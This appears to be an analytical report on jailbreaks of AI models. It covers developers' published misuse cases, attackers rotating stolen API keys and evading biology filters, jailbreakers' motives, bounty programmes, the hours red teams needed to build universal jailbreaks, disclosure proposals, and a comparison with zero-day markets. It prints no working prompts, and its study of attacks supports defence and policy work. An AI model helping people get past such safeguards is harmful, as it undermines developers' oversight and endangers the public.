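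When someone uses a stolen API key, the developer attributes the requests to the key's legitimate owner. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties, media and think tanks for a month. The activist's software switched between keys to blend in with the owners' normal traffic. Anthropic caught the activist, who had targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14 of them. Someone with a single target would have been much harder to notice.

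Developers can't see what happens on other companies' models or on private machines. The virology platform split its traffic between companies, so Anthropic might have a record of some requests while a competitor had the answers to the most dangerous ones. A researcher in China who used Claude to write software for jamming radars also ran a model on an internal network. Developers get no logs when someone runs their open-weight models on private hardware, so a jailbreak or an uncensored model used there can come to light only if the user talks, someone seizes the computer, or a victim traces the attack. The published cases include almost no information about this kind of use.

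### What the cases suggest about the strongest models

Apart from one case of copying by a competitor, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos, its best-defended models. Anthropic credits its safeguards, but people with a jailbreak for those models may instead be too careful to be caught.

Two cases support Anthropic's explanation, because the records show people trying stronger models or settling for weaker ones. The Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu had money, expertise and a strong motive, and had been using hundreds of fake accounts. If a jailbreak that reliably unlocked Fable's hacking skills had been circulating among such companies in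 mid-2026, Zhipu would probably have found it or bought it.

In the second case, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. Anthropic's biology filters confined this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are less capable and have weaker protection. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mainly clerical help. The researcher disguised their location and identity, so they were willing to evade controls, but they apparently had no way past the best filters.

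Neither case rules out a jailbreak that a few people keep to themselves. The cases are better evidence of what people can buy or learn through contacts, and like the forum evidence, they suggest that good methods for the best-defended models are scarce.

### Arrests, but of users

Police have made arrests over AI-assisted attacks, but the cases in Japan concern people who used a chatbot, not people who sold jailbroken access. In December 2025, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old accused of obtaining about 7.25 million membership records from an internet café chain, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). He had written the program with ChatGPT and told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun. Seven months later, police arrested an 18-year-old over the same attack, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over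 Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026). The 18-year-old denied parts of the allegations.

Police say another suspect, a 15-year-old boy, found a flaw in an anime streaming service by studying its network traffic, then used ChatGPT to write a program that cancelled more than 46,000 subscriptions, according to The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service*. It is unclear whether any of these teenagers had to get past ChatGPT's guardrails. A program that sends the same request thousands of times can look like ordinary automation, and a user can leave out its purpose.

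Nobody seems to have been convicted of selling jailbroken AI. In the closest case, Storm-2139, Microsoft's complaint relies on laws against unauthorised computer access, getting around copyright protection, trademark abuse and racketeering. The access claim depends heavily on the stolen keys. A seller who paid for an account and resold jailbroken answers would still break the developer's terms, but prosecutors would probably find it harder to prove unauthorised access.

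This leaves little court evidence. A criminal trial could produce seized computers, chat logs and sales records, and show how many customers a seller had and where the jailbreak came from. Microsoft's complaint contains some of this information, but it is the plaintiff's account, and nobody will challenge it in court if the defendants never appear.

### What developers publish and what they hold back

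AI companies decide which cases the public hears about. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as its most notable and novel, and says they are not typical. A separate Anthropic study of hacking-related misuse drew on 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, many times the number of hacking operations it has described individually. Ordinary cases are therefore mostly missing from the public record, as are cases that a company would find embarrassing or has agreed with police to keep quiet.

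Misuse of some models becomes known only if outsiders investigate. Security firms, rather than the models' developers, revealed which models Kriminal and Xanthorox ran on, although Todd notes that Kriminal appeared in Google's search results and had a public price list. A model may have few published misuse cases only because its developer publishes little.

Developers give several reasons for leaving out details. Microsoft excluded the images and prompts from its court filings to stop harmful content from circulating further, and withheld the identities of two people in the United States to protect possible criminal investigations. In its biology cases, Anthropic left out the institutions, countries, organisms and techniques. It did not accuse the scientists of intending harm, and feared that naming them or their laboratories would put them at risk. It also published only a small sample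 of the techniques for extracting Claude's reasoning.

Critics object that outsiders can't check the results. After the September report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic was again saying things "that cannot be verified" and that the media repeated them without question. Others had complained that the November 2025 espionage report left out the server addresses and file signatures that security firms usually publish to help others look for the same attacker.

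The criticism about attacker infrastructure applies less to the 2026 report, which lists domains, server addresses and accounts for many of the cases. The report also contains snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO. A server address can help confirm that an attack took place, but it does not show how the attacker persuaded Claude to help. To judge whether the bypass was new, an outside researcher would need the conversation or a copy of the prompt to test.

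According to mbgsec, even the general description in the November 2025 report was enough for a knowledgeable reader to repeat the method. Describing an old trick, such as posing as a security tester, does little extra harm because anyone can already find it. The reasons for withholding details are strongest when a technique is new and the developer has not yet repaired the flaw.

Without publishing a working prompt, companies could also state for each case whether the technique was already public, when they first saw it, how long it worked, and whether they have fixed it. This would show how often hidden use involves an undisclosed technique, and it wouldn't help attackers much. Anthropic already shares some findings privately with other AI companies and governments, which may help them defend their own systems. Researchers who estimate the reporting rate from published jailbreaks would miss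 anything shared only in this way.

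## Why finders publish, report, sell or stay silent: interviews, reward terms and paid tests

Investigators can often reconstruct what someone did with a jailbreak, but rarely why they kept it quiet when others post theirs on X. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 about why they attacked language models and what they did with the results. This was within two months of ChatGPT's release, when the activity didn't yet have a settled name.

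### What early jailbreakers wanted

The researchers approached the people who posted most about jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The 28 interviewees included professors, software engineers, a game designer, an artist and somebody who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked on professional red teams, which attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses.

Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or enjoyment. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one answered. Others were worried about the technology, including one who wanted to show people that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have it under control. A few hoped for a job or an audience.

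All of these motives favour publication, because a joke needs an audience, a warning needs readers, and a job-seeker needs something to show employers. None requires the jailbreak to keep working. Interviewees saw attacks stop working from one week to the next, which Inie and colleagues attribute partly to the community's openness, since developers could read the same posts. Many interviewees wanted the developers to fix these flaws. Only one mentioned any criticism for sharing jailbreaks, which came from someone who thought the publicity was turning them into a craze.

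The interviews can't show how common secrecy was, because the researchers recruited people who published openly and probably didn't invite anyone who had kept a good method secret. They also define the activity they studied as non-malicious and shared, and concede that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them.

Even this open community left gaps in the public record. Professional red teamers from different companies already shared an invitation-only Slack workspace. Most interviewees had no system for storing their prompts or the models' answers, and one described his notes as a "jumbled mess". Some working jailbreaks from that winter were probably lost without anyone deciding to keep them secret. Most of the hobbyists spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, so losing a prompt meant losing little work.

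### Users who want the answer

Some ordinary users try to jailbreak chatbots to get specific information, a motive that hardly appears in the interviews. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed about 900 chatbot users, and 120 of them (13.2%) had tried to jailbreak a chatbot for this reason. Similar numbers had tried for entertainment (121) or to explore the chatbot's limits (129), and some gave more than one reason. The survey asked about attempts, so it doesn't show how many succeeded.

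Someone who wants the information has a reason to protect a method that works. But most of these users probably have no real method. They reword a question until the chatbot answers it, then stop. Their jailbreaks never reach the public record, but they would be of little use to anyone else.

Many jailbreakers plausibly follow an unwritten rule to keep good jailbreaks quiet, because posted ones are soon patched. The incentive exists, since criminal forum members report that shared methods last a few days or a week. But no study seems to have asked a broad group of jailbreakers whether they stay silent for this reason. Inie's interviewees kept posting even though they knew that developers read their posts. Losing a jailbreak mattered little to them, because they wanted the discovery more than the forbidden answer and could find another jailbreak in an afternoon.

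Other finders stay silent, or post on social media, because they don't know whom to tell. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the researchers they spoke to had never heard of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, or could not tell which channel applied to their finding. Developers often have two or three addresses for different sorts of flaw. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

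### What legal buyers offer

Until recently, a finder who wanted to be paid legally had few options. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that many earlier bounty programmes had specifically excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic was then offering up to $15,000, and it later raised the maximum to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a filter system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

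In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got a model to answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. In April 2026, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for getting answers to five biology questions. Three months later, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. It may have raised the reward because universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or because it has become more worried about what its models know about biology.

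| Buyer or recipient in 2026 | Payment for a jailbreak | What qualifies | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, private biology programme | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak that passes OpenAI's biosafety challenge | No, participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, public safety programme | Normally none | Mainly hijacked AI agents, leaks of company secrets and evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks excluded |
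| Anthropic, public programme | None | Flaws in infrastructure and code; the company asks for jailbreaks by email | For flaws that qualify, after Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic, channel for Fable 5 | None | Jailbreaks related to hacking | Yes, at a time agreed with Anthropic |
| Google, public programme | None for forbidden content | Three of Google's four categories of prompt attack | For flaws that qualify |
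| 0DIN (Mozilla) | $500 to $1,000 | Jailbreaks of widely used models from many companies | 0DIN publishes after repair and can credit the finder |

OpenAI's large reward covers a small area, so someone with a universal jailbreak for fraud could not claim it. The jailbreak also would not normally qualify for the public programme that OpenAI (2026) opened in March, although OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and that it can fix in a specific way. Google directs reports of forbidden content to separate channels, according to Longpre and colleagues.

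0DIN, run by Firefox maker Mozilla, pays for flaws in other companies' models. Its *Program Scope* lists only $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails, compared with $15,000 for extracting the model's weights. It pays nothing for jailbreaking Claude or Grok into discussing illegal drugs, presumably because that is too easy. The listed price may not be a firm limit, since 0DIN's general terms would allow up to $5,000 for a jailbreak it rates "high" severity.

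OpenAI's reward is at least 50 times 0DIN's listed price, but OpenAI is buying something much rarer. Criminal sellers seldom name a price for a jailbreak technique, so it is hard to say whether legal buyers pay more or less than illegal ones.

0DIN pays only people who submit government-issued photo identification, and it excludes residents of several sanctioned countries, including Iran and North Korea. Anthropic's public programme also excludes residents of countries under US sanctions. A 16-year-old hobbyist might need a parent's consent to be paid. A jailbreaker in Tehran could report a flaw for free but couldn't sell it to 0DIN. A criminal who wants to stay anonymous couldn't sell to 0DIN either. These rules have good legal reasons, but they exclude some of the people with the most reason to sell elsewhere.

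A secret is hard to sell because a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Anthropic's rules for its public programme forbid finders to demand payment as a condition of disclosure, so finders must trust the company to treat them fairly. 0DIN recommends that finders first send a summary that names the model. It replies within three business days with the likely payment, and the finder can then decide whether to hand over the details. A criminal can avoid the problem by putting the jailbreak inside a wrapper, so that buyers can use it without seeing it.

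Some finders give up more than others by signing a non-disclosure agreement. For the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, public credit was part of the reward, and OpenAI's programme takes it away. A person who mainly wants money loses little by signing. Someone who wants continuing access to a jailbroken model has to compare a single payment with months of use. Nobody seems to have tested whether larger rewards persuade this last group, whose jailbreaks matter most, to report them.

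### Repaired but missing from the record

Jailbreaks reported under non-disclosure agreements and those kept for private use are both missing from the public record. Developers can fix the ones reported to them, while those kept private still let their holders bypass the guardrails. Counting every missing jailbreak as a live threat would therefore produce too high an estimate.

Much material may be missing from the public record because of legitimate testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to build universal jailbreaks. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government when it identifies significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the new safeguards independently. These arrangements let more people who can act on a flaw learn about it without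 making it public.

Some of these flaws have also not been fully repaired. In a footnote to its June announcement about Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A repair at one company also doesn't protect the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same weakness. OpenAI could therefore block a technique that still works on another company's model. A tester who had signed OpenAI's agreement would then know a working jailbreak for that other model but might not be allowed to warn anyone.

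Anthropic has addressed this problem for ordinary security flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Its public bounty rules repeat the promise but exclude jailbreaks, so a person who emails a jailbreak to Anthropic can't be certain that the promise applies.

0DIN tries to contact the affected company and offers it the full report, but the company has to opt in. For flaws in applications built on AI models, 0DIN sets a deadline of 120 days from making contact, after which it publishes. For flaws in the models themselves, it waits to publish until it judges that the flaw no longer matters on mainstream models. If the developer never fixes a jailbreak that 0DIN has bought, the jailbreak could therefore stay unpublished too, even though the finder reported it properly.

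Confidentiality covers failures as well as successes, so a participant in OpenAI's programme who spent 40 hours without success can't publish that. If outsiders know only that nobody won, they can't tell whether ten people tried for an evening or 500 people tried for a month. Developers could publish the number of participants and the hours they spent without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

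### How many hours a new jailbreak takes

A few published tests include the time experts spent finding a jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of work on more than 30 systems, the latest from October 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. It also timed its experts as they jailbroke two leading models, released six months apart, for requests about the misuse of biology. They needed ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one.

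The 40-fold increase comes from comparing two different tasks. On the earlier model, the experts found and applied a flaw that was already public, while on the later one they had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The increase therefore measures how much harder it became to get in by any means, not how much harder it became to invent a jailbreak. The seven hours are the more useful figure for estimating the work that goes into a secret jailbreak.

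The hours also vary a great deal by subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (Davies, 2025), reported five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute found almost no correlation between a model's capability, measured by its score on a science test, and its resistance to attack. It concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it.

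By May 2026, the hacking safeguards on at least one model also took hours to get past. Davies' team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That isn't equivalent to the seven hours in the earlier test, because getting some hacking tips may be easier than building a universal jailbreak.

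Developers' own tests involve far more hours and fewer successes. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the 3,000-hour trial of Anthropic's filters by Sharma and colleagues. Its 183 active participants spent about 16 hours each, more than twice as long as the institute's experts needed on their harder model. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, reports that an outside bounty on Fable 5 also produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. At the end of June 2026, three weeks after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for it.

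The difference comes partly from the defences and partly from how each organiser defined success. Total hours also overstate how much a crowd has tried, because if 183 people each work for 16 hours, many will spend the first several trying the same obvious ideas. The institute's red team began its seven hours with experience from earlier tests, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. Seven hours is therefore probably close to the minimum for the models of 2025, and a crowd's failure over 3,000 hours doesn't prove that a small expert team would also have failed.

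Human hours may soon be a poor measure. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A program can work all night without an expert, but it tends to leave more traces. In another test that The Star described, the institute's software sent thousands of questions to a model before the model complied, and a developer that monitors its traffic has a good chance of noticing that. Someone who wants to stay hidden may have to choose between working by hand and risking detection.

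### What the hours mean for someone who keeps the result

Suppose someone needs a working jailbreak all year and posts each one on a forum, where it lasts a week. If each replacement takes ten minutes on a weakly defended model, staying supplied takes less than nine hours a year. If each takes seven hours on a strongly defended model, it takes 364 hours, or about nine full working weeks. If keeping the method private makes it last six months, the person needs only two a year, which saves about eight hours on the weakly defended model and 350 hours on the strongly defended one.

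The six-month figure is invented, and the next jailbreak might be easier to find than the last. But the calculation shows that better guardrails both reduce the number of working jailbreaks and give each finder a stronger reason to hide the ones that remain. Inie's interviewees could replace a lost jailbreak in an afternoon at most, so they risked little by sharing. A hobbyist who had spent weeks on a jailbreak for one of the strongest models of 2026 would have more to lose by posting it.

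A determined group could also afford seven hours of expert work. If an expert charges $200 an hour, a new jailbreak for the institute's harder model costs about $1,400 to develop. A buyer who can hire the expert has no reason to pay much more for someone else's undisclosed jailbreak. At the time, OpenAI was offering $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology, so a finder with those skills would have earned far more by reporting it than by selling it to that buyer.

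Three things weaken this comparison. Few people have the institute's skills, and a buyer who can't find someone who does might pay much more than $1,400. The reward is also uncertain, because OpenAI's April terms promised the full sum only to the first person to succeed. And a criminal seller can charge many customers for access to the same jailbreak, while OpenAI pays only once.

### Proposals for open flaw reporting

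Reformers want to make reporting a flaw about as easy as posting it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and found they differed in nearly every respect. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd has seven fields, while one from MITRE, a US research organisation, has 53. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. A finder whose jailbreak works on models from four companies may have to complete four different forms. Even then, the companies often don't get the information they need, such as the exact model version and whether the finder reached the model through a website or another company's product.

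FLARE-AI, the team's own tool, replaces these forms with one. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Only six questions are compulsory. The finder can save the report without sending it, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. Following the group's 2025 paper on flaw disclosure, the tool accepts reports of every kind of flaw, including jailbreaks that a developer's own programme would turn away. Developers who receive such a report can still ignore it.

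*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly proposes coordination centres that work by subscription. Meta, for example, would automatically receive every report tagged with the name of one of its models, and a government agency could subscribe to all reports about hacking. This would help most with flaws that affect several companies, which finders currently have to report to one company at a time.

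Nobody knows yet whether any of this will increase reporting, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. They tested early versions of the form with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws they had found, and fixed the confusing parts. A better form should help people who want to report but give up, though it offers nothing to someone making money from a jailbreak.

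Both papers also call for a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. Anthropic makes such a promise in its public bounty policy, but it alone decides who has acted in good faith, and the programme doesn't cover jailbreaks. A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors or other companies.

The problem is most serious for image generators. A researcher who shows that a jailbreak produces child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by keeping the evidence or sending it to the developer. Only one of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues examined had guidance on this. FLARE-AI stops such reports and refers the finder to the appropriate authorities. Until the law is clearer, some honest finders will reasonably stay silent about these flaws.

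### Does publication help attackers?

One objection to more openness is that criminals can also use published flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's test is good evidence for this, because its experts got past the earlier model in ten minutes with a flaw that was already public. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects the same concern. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports in one place adds another danger, since a thief could steal a whole list of unrepaired flaws.

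The same ten-minute test also supports the case for publishing. The flaw was public, so the developer could have repaired it before the institute tested the model. On the later model, the experts had to invent a new method, probably because that developer had done more to defend against known ones. In Inie and colleagues' account of ChatGPT's first winter, open sharing helped developers close holes within weeks. Anthropic also cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find and responsibly publish software flaws.

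That view rests on experience with software, where a patch usually removes the flaw. It applies less well to jailbreaks, because the same trick often works again after a fix if it is reworded, as Timm and colleagues found. The case for waiting is strongest when a technique is new, works on several companies' best models, and none of the companies can block it yet. The case is weak when criminals have been sharing the technique for months, because secrecy then protects little.

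Finders can reduce the remaining conflict by separating the report from the method. A public entry could list the affected model, the date, the type of harm, the hours of work and whether the developer has repaired the flaw, while the prompt goes only to the companies concerned. An attacker would learn little from the entry except that the model can be jailbroken, which anyone can already assume of most models. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of reports that a thief could steal, although each recipient still has to protect its own copy.

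## How far the comparison with zero-day markets holds

Researchers have sold secret software flaws since the late 1990s, and outsiders know far more about that trade than about the trade in jailbreaks. Brokers publish price lists, Google counts the flaws that attackers exploit each year, and one private group has let researchers study its stock. These records give the best measurements of how long a flaw stays secret and how often someone else finds it. Whether those measurements apply to jailbreaks depends on how similar jailbreaks are to software flaws.

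### Who buys software exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a program's security. An exploit is code that uses the flaw, for example to take control of someone else's phone. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) distinguish three markets by who receives the flaw first.

In the white market, finders report the flaw to the software's maker, who can fix it and may pay a bounty. Google paid about $17 million in bounties in 2025, according to the news site ForkLog. Its record reward was $605,000, paid in 2022 for a chain of five Android flaws. The security firm Trend Micro also acquires flaws. According to the Zero Day Initiative's *Published Advisories*, it protects its customers with filters while the maker works on a patch, then publishes the details.

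In the grey market, the first buyer is usually a government, a military or a defence contractor, which may tell the maker about the flaw later or never. ForkLog reports that Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offers up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and up to $5 million for an Android one. For those prices, the exploit must take over the phone without any action by its owner and leave no trace. The Russian broker Operation Zero has advertised as much as $20 million. SecurityWeek noted that its rivals offered much less, but Operation Zero's head replied that those rivals probably paid more than their old price lists suggested.

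Prices also depend on the target. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* reports that Nvwa, a defunct Chinese buying programme, listed much lower prices for flaws in edge devices (such as routers and firewalls) than for exploits of the computers and phones behind them.

The black market supplies criminals. According to CPO Magazine, the US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that some of the largest Russia-based ransomware groups are rich enough to buy zero-days too.

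### Why buyers pay for exclusivity

An exploit loses much of its value when the product's maker fixes the flaw, and every additional holder makes that more likely. If each holder independently has a 10% chance per year of exposing the flaw through careless use or a leak, the flaw has a 90% chance of staying secret for a year with one holder and about a 35% chance with ten.

Ablon and Bogart found that buyers generally demand exclusivity. Some sellers lease an exploit to one customer for about two years instead of selling it outright, though they can't really enforce the terms. One research team complained that a broker had resold its exploits to several parties. Brokers don't tell the software's maker about a flaw, because a fix would ruin the exploit. This allows them to pay far more than a bounty programme, whose sponsor wants to fix the flaw.

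Keeping a flaw secret puts everyone else who uses the software at risk. A government that buys an iPhone exploit to read one suspect's messages leaves the same hole in its own citizens' phones, and anyone who finds the flaw independently can use it against them. The US government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to keep a flaw or report it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to report one. The debate therefore depends heavily on estimates of the rediscovery rate.

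Theft can also end exclusivity. Peter Williams, who worked for a US company, stole eight zero-day exploits between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to the Russian broker Operation Zero for about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, according to Cybersecurity Help's *US sanctions Russian cyber broker Operation Zero*. The tools were meant for the US government, MeriTalk reports, while the broker publicly advertised sales to the Russian government. A court sentenced Williams to more than seven years in prison, and the United States sanctioned the broker in February 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the sanctions as the first enforcement of a US law on intellectual property theft.

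Williams received about $160,000 per exploit, a small fraction of the maximum prices that brokers advertise. The price may have been low because the exploits were stolen or because they targeted something less valuable than phones, but the case is still a reason to treat published price lists as advertising.

### How long secret flaws last

RAND obtained its data from a private research group that it calls BUSBY. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and RAND checked what had happened to the flaw behind each one:

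| State of the flaw when RAND checked | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in software that the maker still maintained | 66 |
| Still secret, in software that will never get another update | 13 |
| Found and made public by someone else | 75 |
| Removed by accident when the maker rewrote the code | 21 |
| Made public by BUSBY itself | 8 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

Ablon and Bogart estimated how long the flaws behind the 127 exploits with suitable dates stayed secret after BUSBY found them. Many were still secret when the study ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. RAND therefore used the statistical methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The mean lifetime was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.4 to 8.8 years, and the median was about five years. A quarter of the flaws became public within 18 months, while another quarter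 stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

No feature of a flaw reliably predicted how long it would last, though 127 exploits may be too few to reveal one. Nine exploits relied on flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders. Seven of these flaws became public, after just under a year and a half on average, and the other two disappeared when the code was rewritten. This is a tiny group, but a flaw offered for sale may well be easier to find, or already known to more people, than one a team finds itself.

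A second study measured how long attackers used flaws before the public knew about them. For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras searched records from about 11 million computers running software from Symantec, the security company where both then worked. They identified malicious files through antivirus signatures and then looked up when those files had first appeared, as *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) explains. They counted a zero-day attack if a file had appeared before the flaw it exploited was disclosed. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited this way, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used in zero-day attacks. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average.

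RAND's 6.9 years run from a flaw's discovery, whether or not anyone used it, while Bilge and Dumitras's 312 days run from the first trace of an attack. An attack gives defenders something to find, so a flaw in use should stay secret for less time than an unused one. The Symantec method could also detect only flaws that somebody eventually disclosed, so its average leaves out the longest-lived ones.

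### How often someone else finds the same flaw

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in four widely used programs. Overall, 12.7% had at least one independent duplicate, meaning that a different party had reported the same flaw.

| Software | Flaws | With an independent duplicate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
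| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

People often quote a higher range of 15 to 20%, which comes from the July 2017 version that Schneier (2017) announced on his blog in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. In October, Herr and colleagues lowered the figures for both browsers after finding, for instance, that many of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeat reports by Google's own testing software or by the same person. They also withdrew a thought experiment from July, in which they had suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

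Few people report a flaw that is already public, so duplicates enter these records only between the first report and the public repair. For some open-source projects, that period may be as short as a week. The true rate of rediscovery is therefore probably higher than the recorded rate. OpenSSL's low figure is also doubtful, because two teams found its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one of them.

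RAND's estimate is much lower. Its researchers found that outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in BUSBY's stock in a typical year and 0.87% in a typical 90 days. Herr and colleagues found duplicates for 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws within three months. They dispute RAND's conclusion but acknowledge that the two studies addressed different questions.

The studies used different collections of flaws. Herr's came from public reports on popular programs that many people search, often with similar automated tools that tend to find the same flaws. BUSBY's came from a small, highly skilled team that looked for flaws that would make reliable exploits, and sometimes went deeper into the code than automated tools usually reach. About 60% of the team's exploits targeted closed-source software, mostly from Microsoft.

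The two studies also counted different events. Herr's team counted cases where two parties reported the same flaw to its maker, while RAND counted secret flaws that became public. If a Russian agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, RAND would still have recorded the flaw as unknown. Neither study can measure how often two secret stocks overlap, which a government deciding whether to keep a flaw would most like to know. Herr's team mentions, as a rough clue, that someone else had already found one of five serious flaws leaked from the NSA's collection, and that attackers had used it. The team urges scepticism about this rate because nothing indicates what share of the agency's stock leaked.

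Part of the disagreement may also come from how RAND calculated its yearly figure, which fits poorly with its own estimate of lifetimes. If 5.76% of secret flaws became public every year, their mean lifetime would be about 17 years. RAND's estimated mean is 6.9 years, which implies that 13 or 14% become public each year under the constant risk its model assumes. That is close to Herr's overall rate. The yearly figure is a median, so a few years with many discoveries barely affect it. The stock used to calculate it also includes exploits whose status was uncertain or that had disappeared in rewrites. A range of 6 to 14% a year is therefore a fairer reading of the RAND data than 5.76% alone.

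### Counting the zero-days that attackers use

Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days that attackers used before a patch was available. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google could name a likely user for 42 of the 90. It attributed 18 of these to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware mainly to governments, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). 2025 was the first year Google attributed more zero-days to such companies than to traditional state espionage groups. It attributed at least ten to groups linked to China and nine to criminals seeking money.

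Zero-day counts include only the cases that somebody detected and disclosed. Google thinks its count of 14 flaws in edge devices is too low, because most such devices can't run the security software that would reveal an attack. It also gives two explanations for a sharp fall in detected browser attacks since 2021 and 2022: browsers have become harder to attack, and attackers have become better at hiding. The same explanations could account for the lack of reported misuse of the best-defended AI models.

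### Zero-days and jailbreaks side by side

The answers for jailbreaks differ so much between hosted and open-weight models that the two need separate columns.

| | Software zero-day | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attack runs | On the victim's device or network | On the developer's servers | On the user's own machine |
| Who can see it | The victim, with suitable security software | The developer, unless it stores no records for that customer | Only the user |
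| Speed of repair | The maker issues a patch, but users may delay installing it for months | Sometimes within weeks and for everyone at once, though often only partly | No repair for copies already downloaded |
| Lifetime while secret | 6.9 years on average in RAND's sample | Unknown; those shared on forums last a few days or a week | As long as anyone keeps the copy |
| Substitutes | Another flaw, usually after weeks of expert work | Plentiful for weakly defended models, scarce for the best | Free uncensored models |
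| Price | Advertised offers of up to $20 million | Up to $50,000 from a developer; criminals rarely name a price | Probably close to nothing |
| Known buyers | Makers, brokers, governments, spyware companies, criminals | Developers, bounty companies and customers of criminal services | None |

### Why the parallel is weak for hosted models

Someone who finds a flaw in Windows can test the exploit on their own copy. Ablon and Bogart describe researchers who run an exploit about 1,000 times on each version of the target before they trust it. But anyone testing a jailbreak for Claude has to send every attempt to Anthropic. Even checking that an old jailbreak still works gives the company another chance to notice it, so a stock of jailbreaks for hosted models is harder to keep working than a stock of software exploits.

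Fixes are also simpler to deliver for hosted models. Software makers depend on their customers to install a patch, and Herr and colleagues point out that many organisations wait for months. The developer of a hosted model can apply a fix without waiting for customers, although the fix is more likely to be partial.

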